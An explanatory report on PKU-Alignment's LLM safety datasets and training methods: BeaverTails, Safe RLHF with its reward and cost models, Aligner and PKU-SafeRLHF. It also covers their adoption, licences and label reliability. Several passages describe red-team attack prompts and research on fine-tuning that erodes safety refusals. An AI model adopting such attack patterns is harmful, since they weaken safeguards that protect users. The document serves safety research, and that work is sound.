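# PKU-Alignment's open datasets and methods: adoption, citation and criticism

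## What did PKU-Alignment release, and how do its datasets and methods work?

PKU-Alignment is a research team at Peking University, led by Yaodong Yang, that works on making large language models safer and less toxic and shares its code and data openly. The university's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* page lists the BeaverTails dataset, the Safe RLHF training method and the Aligner model among the team's achievements.

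PKU-Alignment's work starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant then trains to score well with that second model. But the more helpful answer is sometimes the more harmful one. Step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine are helpful and very harmful, while a flat refusal is harmless and useless. Annotators who have to give one overall verdict must each decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and they will decide differently. PKU-Alignment therefore used decoupled annotation, in which annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the training algorithm weighs the two. Four releases between mid-2023 and mid-2024 grew out of this idea.

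### BeaverTails (2023)

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected more than 28,000 prompts, largely from Anthropic's public red-team data, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. They kept only the first question of each conversation and added context where a question was too terse. For the first version of the dataset, they used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model from early 2023, to generate several answers to each of about 7,700 of these prompts, with a high sampling temperature (1.5) so that the answers would differ. Annotators label QA pairs, each consisting of one prompt and one answer.

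Annotation had two stages. In the first, a crowdworker checked each QA pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. The pair got the label "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. The label covers the whole exchange, so a pair with a hostile question counts as safe if the answer defuses it. Most moderation tools of the time scored each utterance separately and would have flagged the question regardless of the answer.

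In the second stage, an annotator saw a prompt with all its answers and their safety labels, and ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, safe answers had to be placed above unsafe ones. Since the labels already determine the order of a safe and an unsafe answer, the harmlessness ranking adds information only when two answers have the same label. Annotators could flag a label they thought was wrong, and the research team then rechecked the comparison.

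The first version, BeaverTails-30k, has 30,207 QA pairs, 57.32% of them unsafe, from 7,774 prompts, and 30,144 ranked pairs of answers for each of the two criteria. BeaverTails-330k has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 ranked pairs per criterion. Its name is a little misleading because the labels cover 99,734 distinct QA pairs, from 16,851 prompts, with more than three crowdworkers labelling each pair on average. It therefore has about 3.3 times as many distinct QA pairs as the first version, rather than the eleven times a reader would expect from the names.

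### Safe RLHF (October 2023)

The training method followed on 19 October 2023, when Dai (2023) submitted the first version of *Safe RLHF*. The conference version, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The method trains two scoring models instead of the one used in ordinary RLHF.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number R. For a pair in which annotators preferred answer p to answer q, its loss is

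−log σ(R(p) − R(q)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is small when p scores well above q. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. This is fine when the aim is simply "more helpful", but it means that no particular score marks the line between safe and unsafe.

The cost model has to supply that line. It learns from the harmlessness rankings and from the safety labels. Take a pair in which annotators judged answer a more harmful than answer b, and let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

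−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a)·C(a)) − log σ(s(b)·C(b)).

The first term is the same ranking loss as before, except that the "winner" is the more harmful answer, so a higher cost means more harm. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

Suppose a is unsafe with cost 2 and b is safe with cost −1. The ranking term is −log σ(3) = 0.049. The sign terms are −log σ(2) = 0.127 for the unsafe answer and −log σ(1) = 0.313 for the safe one, for a total loss of 0.489. Most of the loss comes from the safe answer because its cost is closer to zero. If both costs rise by 3, to 5 and 2, the ranking term doesn't change, so a pure ranking loss would be the same in both cases. But the safe answer's cost is now on the wrong side of zero, which raises its sign term to 2.127 and the total loss to about 2.18.

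Dai and colleagues justify the sign terms with a "virtual response", an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe answer should rank as more harmful than the virtual response, with probability σ(C − 0), and a safe answer should rank as less harmful, with probability σ(0 − C). These two probabilities give the sign terms. The cost model is therefore still a ranking model, with one added comparison between each real answer and the virtual response, which needs no actual text.

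The group's own check suggests that the extra terms matter a lot. On test data, a model trained only on the first round's harmlessness rankings correctly predicted 69.5% of rankings and 55.4% of safety labels, the latter not far above a coin toss. The full cost model correctly predicted 74.47% of rankings and 95.62% of safety labels.

With both models in place, the language model trains to maximise its average reward subject to the expected-cost constraint:

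average cost + d ≤ 0.

The average runs over prompts and the model's own answers, a relaxation of an earlier condition on every single answer, and d is a safety margin that the researchers choose. To enforce the constraint they use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on cost that changes during training. The language model tries to minimise

−(average reward) + λ·(average cost + d),

while λ moves the other way, by the rule

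ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α·λ(old)·(average cost + d).

Here α is a small step size, and a moving average of recent cost scores estimates the true average. In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0. An average cost of 2 at that point would break the constraint and raise λ to about 1.02, while an average of −2 would lower it to about 0.98. Over many steps, the penalty grows if the model keeps giving unsafe answers and shrinks once its answers are safe, which lets training put more weight on helpfulness. The logarithm keeps λ positive. Each update to the model also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model that the round began with.

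An alternative to the moving multiplier is to subtract a fixed multiple, ν, of the cost from the reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. Small and large values over-optimised one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate values, 1 and 2, still did worse than the moving multiplier. They also ran ordinary RLHF using a single overall ranking of first-round answers. This improved helpfulness notably, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

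The main experiment started with Alpaca-7B and ran the cycle three times, producing the models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the latest model answered a new mix of prompts, crowdworkers labelled and ranked the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the model again. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the mix. Some simple attacks asked for the advantages of something harmful, or for a racist rule written as a Python program.

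| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts from the researchers | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Answer pairs, both safe | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Answer pairs, one safe and one unsafe | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Answer pairs, both unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Margin d | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The counts of unsafe pairs reflect the model's progress because each round's answers came from the newest model. The cost model's accuracy fell after round 1, perhaps partly because blatantly harmful answers had become rarer and the rest were probably harder to classify. From round 2 onward, the margin of 3 required the average cost to reach −3, well within the safe range.

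On the group's evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B in helpfulness with human judges and 244.91 higher with GPT-4. In harmlessness, its lead was 237.98 points with human judges and 268.31 with GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 240 points means winning roughly four comparisons in five.

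These are large effects, and the two kinds of judge agree on their direction. But the 2.45% reflects the combined effect of three rounds of new data, two rounds of red-teaming, a stricter margin and the constrained algorithm. The comparison with single-ranking RLHF used only first-round answers, so it can't show how much of the final drop the constraint produced. The group also wrote part of the evaluation set, including prompts from its own red-teaming. The work was not cheap for a 7-billion-parameter model. Dai and colleagues put annotation at around $70,000 and training equipment at about $120,000.

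### Aligner (early 2024)

Safe RLHF requires changing a model's weights, which people can't do if they only have access through a company's interface. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original, "upstream" model unchanged and adds a small second model. The upstream model answers the question, then the second model, Aligner, reads the question and answer and writes the corrected answer that the user sees.

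Its training data are triples of question, original answer and corrected answer. The researchers gathered about 27,000 questions and had a range of open models answer them, from Alpaca-7B to Vicuna-33B. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and left an answer as it was if it already met the standard. Humans handled about 27% of the corrections. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Aligner learns to give high probability to the corrected answer, given the question and the original, and its loss is

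−log μ(correction | original, question),

where μ is the probability that Aligner assigns.

Training Aligner doesn't require the upstream model's weights. The two models in sequence could reach a given correction through many different first answers, so the probability that they reach it is at least the probability that the upstream model writes this particular original answer times the probability that Aligner turns that answer into the correction. Taking the negative logarithm splits this product into two terms, one for Aligner and one for the upstream model. The second term contains none of Aligner's parameters, so training can't change it and doesn't need to compute it. Training therefore needs only text. In use, Aligner also needs only the words of the question and the answer, not the probabilities that the upstream model gave to those words. One trained Aligner can therefore correct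 the answers of many models, and the group tried it with 11, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The group thinks a small model can rewrite answers because rewriting is easier than composing from scratch. It built versions of Aligner with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Because most answers need only partial changes, training starts with a warm-up in which the "correction" is identical to the original answer, so Aligner learns to copy before it learns when to make changes. In the group's tests, this warm-up improved the final result, most of all with around 10,000 to 50,000 examples.

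Ji and colleagues also extracted a direction in the trained model's internal activations that separates correcting from copying, then added or subtracted it while the model wrote. The amount of rewriting changed almost linearly with the size of the adjustment. This is decent evidence that Aligner learned a graded representation of how much to change, though it doesn't show that the changes are good.

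The resources needed to train Aligner depend only on its own size. The group estimates that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model with full RLHF takes 22.5 times the training resources of a 7-billion-parameter Aligner. However, Aligner requires running a second model for every answer.

### PKU-SafeRLHF (June 2024)

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the last of the four, is a second, more finely graded dataset, published at the computational-linguistics conference ACL in 2025. It contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with safety labels that now cover 19 harm categories, including cybercrime, human trafficking, environmental damage and threats to national security. Some categories still overlap. Economic crime and white-collar crime, for example, have a correlation of 0.55.

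Models wrote most of these prompts, whereas BeaverTails drew on questions written by people. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the group had tuned to follow instructions wrote 63.6% of the prompts, and an uncensored version of WizardLM wrote another 14%. Three small Llama-family models, Alpaca-7B and two successors based on Llama 2 and Llama 3, wrote the answers. The researchers generated one answer per prompt at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, then kept those that were readable and different from one another. Humans and an AI model labelled the results jointly.

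Each unsafe QA pair also has one of three severity levels. Minor harm is short-lived, and the person recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, and it either hurts individuals badly or has a limited effect on groups, so it requires government or professional intervention. Severe harm tends to affect whole groups, lasts a long time and takes national or international resources to repair. PKU-Alignment reused the minor, moderate and severe labels in BeaverTails-V, the multimodal dataset from *Safe RLHF-V*.

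The severity levels are hard to predict from text. A moderation classifier that the group trained on the data distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, but it identified only 47% of the minor cases and 64% of the severe ones.

Annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately for some of the dataset's 166,800 preference pairs, as in BeaverTails, and gave a single overall ranking for the rest. Researchers can compare the two kinds to test decoupled annotation directly. On Hugging Face, PKU-Alignment's *PKU-SafeRLHF* collection keeps the single rankings in a separate set of 81,100 rows.

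Ji and colleagues ran that test on models from all three Alpaca generations, comparing each fine-tuned model with its own starting point. The Llama 2 version won 94.0% of harmlessness comparisons when trained on separate rankings with Safe RLHF, and 88.6% when trained on single rankings with ordinary RLHF. For the original Alpaca-7B, the two approaches were nearly equal on harmlessness (86.5% against 86.1%), although the model trained on separate rankings still scored higher on helpfulness (87.3% against 81.4%). The advantage of decoupling is therefore uneven in these figures, and because the training algorithm changed along with the annotation, the advantage can't be attributed to either one alone.

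The same experiment also tested training on the older dataset, BeaverTails. Alpaca-7B, which generated the answers in BeaverTails-30k, won 83.7% of harmlessness comparisons after this training, close to its result with the new dataset. The Llama 2 version won only 63.8%.

The cost loss printed in the PKU-SafeRLHF paper has the two sign terms but lacks the ranking term, so the version in the Safe RLHF paper is the one to implement. The dataset name "PKU-SafeRLHF" is ambiguous. In the Aligner paper, Ji and colleagues describe PKU-SafeRLHF as preference pairs written solely by Alpaca-7B, which doesn't match the three-model dataset of June 2024. A study that reports training on "PKU-SafeRLHF" may therefore have used either dataset.

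## Who uses the datasets and methods, and for what?

PKU-Alignment publishes its code on GitHub and its data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Both sites display public counters, but these are poor evidence of use. Research papers and companies' technical reports are better evidence because they often state which dataset a team used and for what.

### Stars, downloads and citations

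On GitHub, a star works like a bookmark and a fork is a personal copy of the code. The repository for Dai's Safe RLHF had 1,137 stars and 92 forks on 16 April 2024, eleven months after it opened. It had 1,593 stars and 132 forks on 30 March 2026, and PKU-Alignment's GitHub page showed about 1,600 stars and 133 forks in July 2026. The repository gained roughly 100 stars a month in its first eleven months and about 20 a month after that. People rarely withdraw a star, so the total would stay near 1,600 even if everyone stopped using the code.

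The repository's issues (public questions and bug reports) are somewhat better evidence, because someone who opens an issue has usually tried to run the software. By about the start of 2026, 46 people had opened 63 issues, of which 45 were tagged as questions and only two came in the preceding year. Outsiders evidently ran the code, mostly early on, but four members of the group made all 111 commits (recorded changes to the code).

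Star counts can also be a poor guide to which release matters most. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 185 stars and 6 forks for the BeaverTails repository in October 2026, about a ninth of Safe RLHF's stars. Yet BeaverTails appears repeatedly in papers that describe training or testing, probably because people get the data from Hugging Face without visiting the GitHub page. The repository for Ji and colleagues' Aligner had 170 stars and 8 forks in May 2025.

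Download counts vary far more. Hugging Face showed 10,100 downloads and 71 likes for PKU-SafeRLHF in May 2024. A later, undated copy of PKU-Alignment's page showed 157,000 downloads and 98 likes. The copy probably dates from between June and October 2024, because the dataset had 83,400 rows then and about 164,000 after an October update. In March 2026, the dataset had 6,570 downloads, 96% fewer than in the undated copy, and 171 likes, about three quarters more.

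Much of this swing probably comes from how Hugging Face counts downloads. The displayed figure covers only the last 30 days, as a user notes in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Hugging Face explains in *Datasets Download Stats* that until September 2024 it counted every call to `load_dataset`, the Python command that opens a dataset, so a script that reopened the data on every run added a download each time. Since then, it has counted all files that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download. Hugging Face warns in *Publisher Analytics* that it doesn't deduplicate the figures by user, so someone who returns the next day still counts twice. A few automated jobs could therefore have produced most of the 157,000. Two of the dataset's three companion sets had more downloads in March 2026 than in the 2024 copy,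 which suggests that interest in the data hasn't collapsed.

Citations are harder to inflate, but a citation count combines very different kinds of use. A team adds one citation whether it trains a model on BeaverTails, compares a new method with Safe RLHF, or mentions either one in half a sentence about earlier work. Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF paper ranked 11th, which is not a citation count, on the March 2026 list of the most influential ACL 2025 papers from Paper Digest, a site that ranks research papers.

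### Companies' chat models

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company training its chat models on the group's data. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used BeaverTails in safety training for its Phi-3 small language models, together with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences and several in-house datasets.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes in more detail how Microsoft used the safety data. Microsoft mixed it with ordinary preference data and used the mix first for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and then for direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. An internal red team then attacked the resulting model, and Microsoft used the team's findings to create new data for another round. After several rounds, the models produced on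 average 75% less harmful content on the red team's prompts. It is unclear how much BeaverTails contributed to that, because Microsoft doesn't say how many examples it took from the dataset, and the in-house data targeted the weaknesses that the red team had found.

Microsoft also changed the open data before using it, sometimes by having GPT-4 write new answers. In those cases only the original questions remained, because the safety labels and preference rankings described the old answers. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes almost the same process for a later model, with GPT-4o-mini translating the safety data into the model's other main languages. BeaverTails was therefore still in Microsoft's training mix 20 months after its release.

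Other researchers have reused only the questions. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used 5,000 distinct BeaverTails prompts and had AI agents deliberate over written safety policies to produce reasoning and answers for a new training set. Hostile questions remain useful even after better models make the original answers, which came from a weak 2023 model, less valuable as training examples.

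Developers of the largest models seldom list their safety training data, so any use of the datasets by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in their flagship models is undocumented but can't be ruled out.

### Open reward models

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained ArmoRM, an open reward model, on data from both of the group's text datasets (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). It predicts 19 scores instead of one, for qualities such as correctness, verbosity and code style, and then combines them.

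The only one of the 19 that is specifically about safety comes from BeaverTails-30k. Wang and colleagues converted each safety label to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe and trained the model to predict that number. BeaverTails made up about 5% of the roughly 585,000 examples in this stage, which did not use the preference rankings.

The combined score is

R = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉,

where each r is one of the predicted scores, after a correction that stops long answers from scoring well just for being long. The weights g are never negative and add up to 1. A small network, the gating layer, reads the prompt and sets the weights, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. Wang and colleagues trained this layer on ten preference datasets, including one they call PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

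Like Safe RLHF, ArmoRM scores safety separately, but it has no fixed safety threshold at zero and no constraint, so an unsafe answer can still be preferred if its other scores are high enough. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 92.2, against 87.8 for the model it started from. The gain can't be attributed to BeaverTails alone, because Wang and colleagues also changed the architecture and added seven other datasets.

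Both datasets were still in use for this purpose in May 2026, when *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) listed them among its data. The paper describes PKU-SafeRLHF as a collection of 30,000 instances, which fits an early version better than the June 2024 release.

### Moderation classifiers

Moderation classifiers are the most common use in the documented cases because a classifier has to learn or reproduce judgments about text, and BeaverTails provides several hundred thousand human judgments.

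Some teams trained classifiers on the datasets. *SALAD-Bench* (2024), a safety benchmark, introduced a classifier called MD-Judge, trained on BeaverTails, two chat datasets and its own attack prompts. *ThinkGuard* (2025) had other language models write a critique explaining each BeaverTails label, then fine-tuned a smaller classifier on both the labels and the critiques. *GSPR* (2025) describes a classifier that reasons about safety policies and was trained on a balanced sample from each dataset.

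Other papers, including Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), *AprielGuard* (2025) and *ReasoningShield* (2025), used the data to test classifiers. *ReasoningShield* concerns classifiers that check a model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

| Project | Data from PKU-Alignment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge, in *SALAD-Bench* | QA pairs from BeaverTails' training set | Training |
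| *ThinkGuard* | BeaverTails, as the main training source | Training and testing |
| *GSPR* | 3,000 safe and 3,000 unsafe pairs from BeaverTails-330k; 6,000 and 6,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF | Training |
| *ReasoningShield* | 300 items from the BeaverTails-30k test set for each of two tasks | Testing |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, plus new answers to BeaverTails' test prompts | Testing |
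| *AprielGuard* | BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF | Testing |

ThinkGuard was trained on BeaverTails, so it learned where the dataset's annotators drew the line between safe and unsafe. A good score on BeaverTails' own test set is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on data from elsewhere.

Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples, and had several Qwen models vote on the labels for unlabelled samples. The team mentions the two PKU-Alignment datasets only as test sets. It uses both to test how well Qwen3Guard judges answers, but not how well it judges prompts, which fits the datasets' labels, since these apply to whole QA pairs.

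The team also gave BeaverTails' test prompts to newer reasoning models, had people label the models' reasoning and answers, and published these as a new test set. As with Phi-3, the prompts were reused with new answers.

Test sets also spread when teams copy earlier evaluations. The Qwen team writes that its English tests generally follow the settings of WildGuard, a 2024 classifier from the research institute AI2. Using the same tests makes results comparable, but a dataset can then appear in many papers without each team having judged its labels to be good. Some teams do check the labels. For *CourtGuard* (2026), researchers changed some BeaverTails labels before testing on them.

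### Research on training methods

A model that refuses harmful requests after safety training may stop refusing them when someone fine-tunes it on new data, sometimes even when that data looks harmless. Researchers who work on defences need known harmful examples to measure this effect and to test whether a defence prevents it. BeaverTails-30k is a convenient source because more than half of it is unsafe.

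PKU-Alignment collected unsafe answers so that models could learn to avoid them, and other researchers now also use these answers to test their own defences. *EnchTable* (2025), which studies how to transfer safety to fine-tuned models, uses 1,000 unsafe QA pairs. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses the unsafe part of BeaverTails-30k for its main experiments and PKU-SafeRLHF to train separate reference models, so that the two don't share examples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also uses BeaverTails, alongside a smaller set of 2,483 safety instructions.

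Work on preference learning comes closest to the group's intended purpose. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used data catalogued as *SafeRLHF* to train and test models with DPO and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. A team at South China Normal University extended BeaverTails into a new preference dataset, *Data for: Evol-Preference* (2025), and suggests using 70% of it for supervised fine-tuning and 30% for DPO. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses BeaverTails-V, the image-and-text successor to BeaverTails, with about 30,000 examples for training and about 590 held-out examples for testing.

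*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) appears to confuse BeaverTails-30k's split between training and test data with a split between safe and unsafe pairs. It reports training a model for harmlessness on 27,186 "safe" pairs from the dataset and testing it on 3,021 "unsafe" ones. These figures add up exactly to the dataset's 30,207 pairs, but only about 12,900 of those are safe. *SAFETY-J* (2024) also gives the BeaverTails test set as 3,021 pairs, of which 1,733 are unsafe and 1,288 safe. The mistake does little harm if it is only in the description, but if the researchers really treated all 27,186 pairs as examples of good behaviour, about 57% of those examples were unsafe.

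Some researchers use the group's models to score other models' answers. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) presents a way to train a model on conflicting goals without a reward model. It fine-tunes the weaker base models on BeaverTails first, then scores the trained models' answers with PKU-Alignment's reward and cost models. It flips the sign of the cost to get a harmlessness score, so a cost of −4.71 becomes 4.71. It also compares answers in pairs using the prompts and rubric from the Safe RLHF paper, with GPT-5.1 as judge instead of GPT-4. This second measurement is useful because it could catch problems that the group's cost model misses, although it still relies on the group's rubric.

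These projects rely on PKU-Alignment's work more heavily than papers that only cite Safe RLHF or list it as a rival in a results table. None of the projects builds on Aligner, which is consistent with its low fork count of 8.

### Licences

PKU-Alignment released the Safe RLHF and Aligner code under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the required notices. Stanford's AIMS lab, which republishes safety ratings from Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF, lists that dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people share and adapt it with credit, but not for mainly commercial purposes. A company can therefore build a product with the group's training code, but it needs separate permission to use this dataset or preference data from another source. The BeaverTails GitHub repository is also under Apache 2.0, but that licence doesn't automatically cover data hosted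 on another site.

Non-commercial licences are not much of an obstacle for university researchers, but their effect is less clear when those researchers release a model that others might want to sell. Wang and colleagues note that all of ArmoRM's training datasets allow research use but only some allow commercial use. It is legally unsettled whether a non-commercial licence on training data also restricts the finished model, so a cautious company might avoid such a model. It could instead use data such as NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, which *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* describes alongside the two PKU-Alignment datasets. Aegis 2.0 is under CC BY 4.0, which has no non-commercial clause.

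IBM's experience shows how hard it is to measure the licence's effect. For IBM's family of moderation classifiers, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, took only the first human turn from Anthropic's public conversations, much as PKU-Alignment had done for BeaverTails. They generated new answers with two IBM models and one from Mistral, and three people labelled each prompt-answer pair. Over three phases they collected about 10,000 pairs, a tenth of the number of distinct pairs in BeaverTails-330k.

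IBM would have needed new annotation under any licence, because it wanted separate labels for the prompt and the answer, which BeaverTails doesn't have, and categories that matched its own list of risks. A wish to avoid restrictive terms would also explain why IBM paid for work so similar to what already existed.

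## How reliable are the labels, and do they carry over to newer models?

On average, more than three crowdworkers labelled each QA pair in BeaverTails-330k, which makes it possible to check how often they agreed. Ji and colleagues put agreement at 81.68% for safety labels, 62.39% for helpfulness rankings and 60.91% for harmlessness rankings. These percentages look better than they are, because two people who guess between two options will agree about half the time. The usual correction is

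agreement beyond chance = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance),

where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

In BeaverTails-330k, 44.64% of the labels are "safe" and 55.36% are "unsafe". Two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree 0.4464² + 0.5536² = 50.6% of the time, so agreement beyond chance is about 0.63 for the safety labels. For the rankings, chance agreement is 50% if annotators always choose between two answers and the choices split evenly, which gives about 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness. These figures also assume that the published rates compare two annotators at a time. On these assumptions, the safety labels are fairly reliable, but the rankings are not. A reward model can still learn from noisy rankings because random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pairs, but any single ranking is weak evidence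 of which answer is better.

PKU-Alignment argues for decoupled annotation, in which annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, partly because they agree more often that way. Dai reports agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, compared with 61.65% when annotators gave a single overall ranking. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate rankings but less than 80% of the single ones.

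The harmlessness figure is probably higher because of the rule that safe answers must rank above unsafe ones. In the first round of Safe RLHF, 4,837 of 31,335 answer pairs (15.4%) had one safe and one unsafe answer. If annotators worked from the same safety labels, they had to agree on those pairs. Agreement on the rest would then be only about 60.4%, slightly below the rate for single rankings. The rule doesn't affect the helpfulness figure, but that figure was lower in BeaverTails-330k, at 62.39%. This isn't a strict comparison, because the two datasets contain different answers. Still, the evidence that decoupling makes annotators more consistent is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

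AIJet Data, a data-labelling company, picked about 70 annotators from roughly 200 candidates, and each had to match at least 90% of the research team's answers on a test. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the inspected batches and accepted a batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, helped by the switch to two-stage annotation.

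The crowdworkers' 90% match with the researchers is consistent with their 81.68% agreement with each other. If each crowdworker independently gives the "right" safety label 90% of the time, two of them are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. This suggests that about one individual label in ten differs from the one the researchers would have given.

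### An outside audit

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for label errors without paying people to relabel everything. They used an off-the-shelf model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and assumed that close neighbours share the same true label. A "safe" label is suspect if the answer's nearest neighbours are all labelled "unsafe".

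The method counts how often an example and its two nearest neighbours have matching or conflicting labels. From these counts it estimates how often safe conversations are labelled unsafe and how often unsafe ones are labelled safe. It then ranks the examples by how strongly their labels conflict with their neighbours' labels, uses the estimated error rates to decide how many to flag, and corrects the flagged labels.

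Zhu and colleagues corrected 6.96% of the labels in BeaverTails and 4.46% in SafeRLHF, the 2023 preference data from the Safe RLHF project. One answer in BeaverTails, "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books", had an unsafe label.

The corrected share is probably lower than the true error rate. For BeaverTails, the method estimated that 15.4% of truly safe conversations had an unsafe label and 11.1% of truly unsafe ones had a safe label, which together imply that about 13% of labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues also checked 200 examples from each dataset by hand, with these results:

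| | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the method corrected | 6.96% | 4.46% |
| Errors in the hand check, original labels | 10.67% | 8.49% |
| Errors in the hand check, corrected labels | 4.12% | 3.37% |

With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The check also wasn't fully independent, because the human annotator read ChatGPT's explanations before deciding. But an error rate near 10% for BeaverTails matches the rate implied by how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

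The audit makes mistakes too. One SafeRLHF prompt asks how vaccines cause autism, and the answer describes a supposed mechanism at length before stating that no scientific evidence supports the link. The original label of unsafe fits the group's rule against misinformation about safety, but the audit changed it to safe. In a larger check on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, people confirmed only 415 of 1,000 flagged labels as errors. They also found 189 errors among 1,000 labels that the method hadn't flagged.

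The method may work better on BeaverTails because many examples' nearest neighbours are probably exact copies of the same QA pair, labelled by other crowdworkers. Zhu and colleagues ran it on more than 300,000 BeaverTails conversations and describe no step for removing duplicates. Copies must have the same true label, so in those cases the audit amounts to a vote among annotators.

The audit's figures for two Anthropic datasets are much higher, at 15.11% and 12.36%, but they don't show that PKU-Alignment's labels are better. The first dataset records which of two conversations is less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even when both were harmful, which created many of the errors. When they ran the method on intact pairs, it flagged 5.4% of them. For the second dataset, they gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation,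 so a harmless opening line can be labelled harmful.

Correcting the training labels improved classifiers only slightly. The language model BERT scored 88.44% when trained and tested on the original BeaverTails labels and 92.14% when trained and tested on the corrected ones, but most of that gain came from the cleaner test set. On test examples where the original and corrected labels agreed, BERT improved only from 91.64% to 92.05%. Across BERT and GPT-2 on both of PKU-Alignment's datasets, the gain on such examples was between 0.4 and 1.1 points.

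Label noise is therefore a bigger problem for testing than for training. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong and the errors are random, a perfect classifier would score about 90%, and small differences between classifiers near that score mean little. A classifier that scores well above 90%, as the group's first cost model did on safety labels, was either tested on cleaner data or learned to predict the annotators' mistakes as well as their correct labels.

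### How errors spread through rankings and repeated rows

A wrong safety label can also reverse the harmlessness ranking. Suppose two answers are both safe, and the first gives better advice. An annotator would normally rank the first one higher. If a crowdworker has wrongly labelled it unsafe, the rule that safe answers rank above unsafe ones forces it below the second. The cost model is then trained on both the wrong label and the wrong ranking, and each pushes up the cost it assigns to the better answer. The ranking of two unsafe answers can also be reversed if the worse one is wrongly labelled safe.

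Annotators could flag a label that looked wrong, which would catch some of these cases. The rule also applies only when two answers have different labels. This happened in 15.4% of pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF, so label errors can't have forced more than that share of the rankings. Label errors don't affect the helpfulness rankings, because annotators ignored safety when they made them.

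The repeated rows in BeaverTails-330k can also inflate a classifier's test scores, because the classifier can remember texts it saw in training. Each QA pair appears about three times on average, sometimes with conflicting labels. If three crowdworkers labelled a pair and a researcher moves a random tenth of all rows into a test set, any row for that pair in the test set has a 99% chance of having at least one copy in the training data.

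Even with exact copies removed, a random split would still put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, because each prompt has about six different answers. Splitting by prompt prevents this and also keeps exact copies together. Ji and colleagues don't say whether the test split of the larger version keeps copies together, so researchers who use it should check for overlap first.

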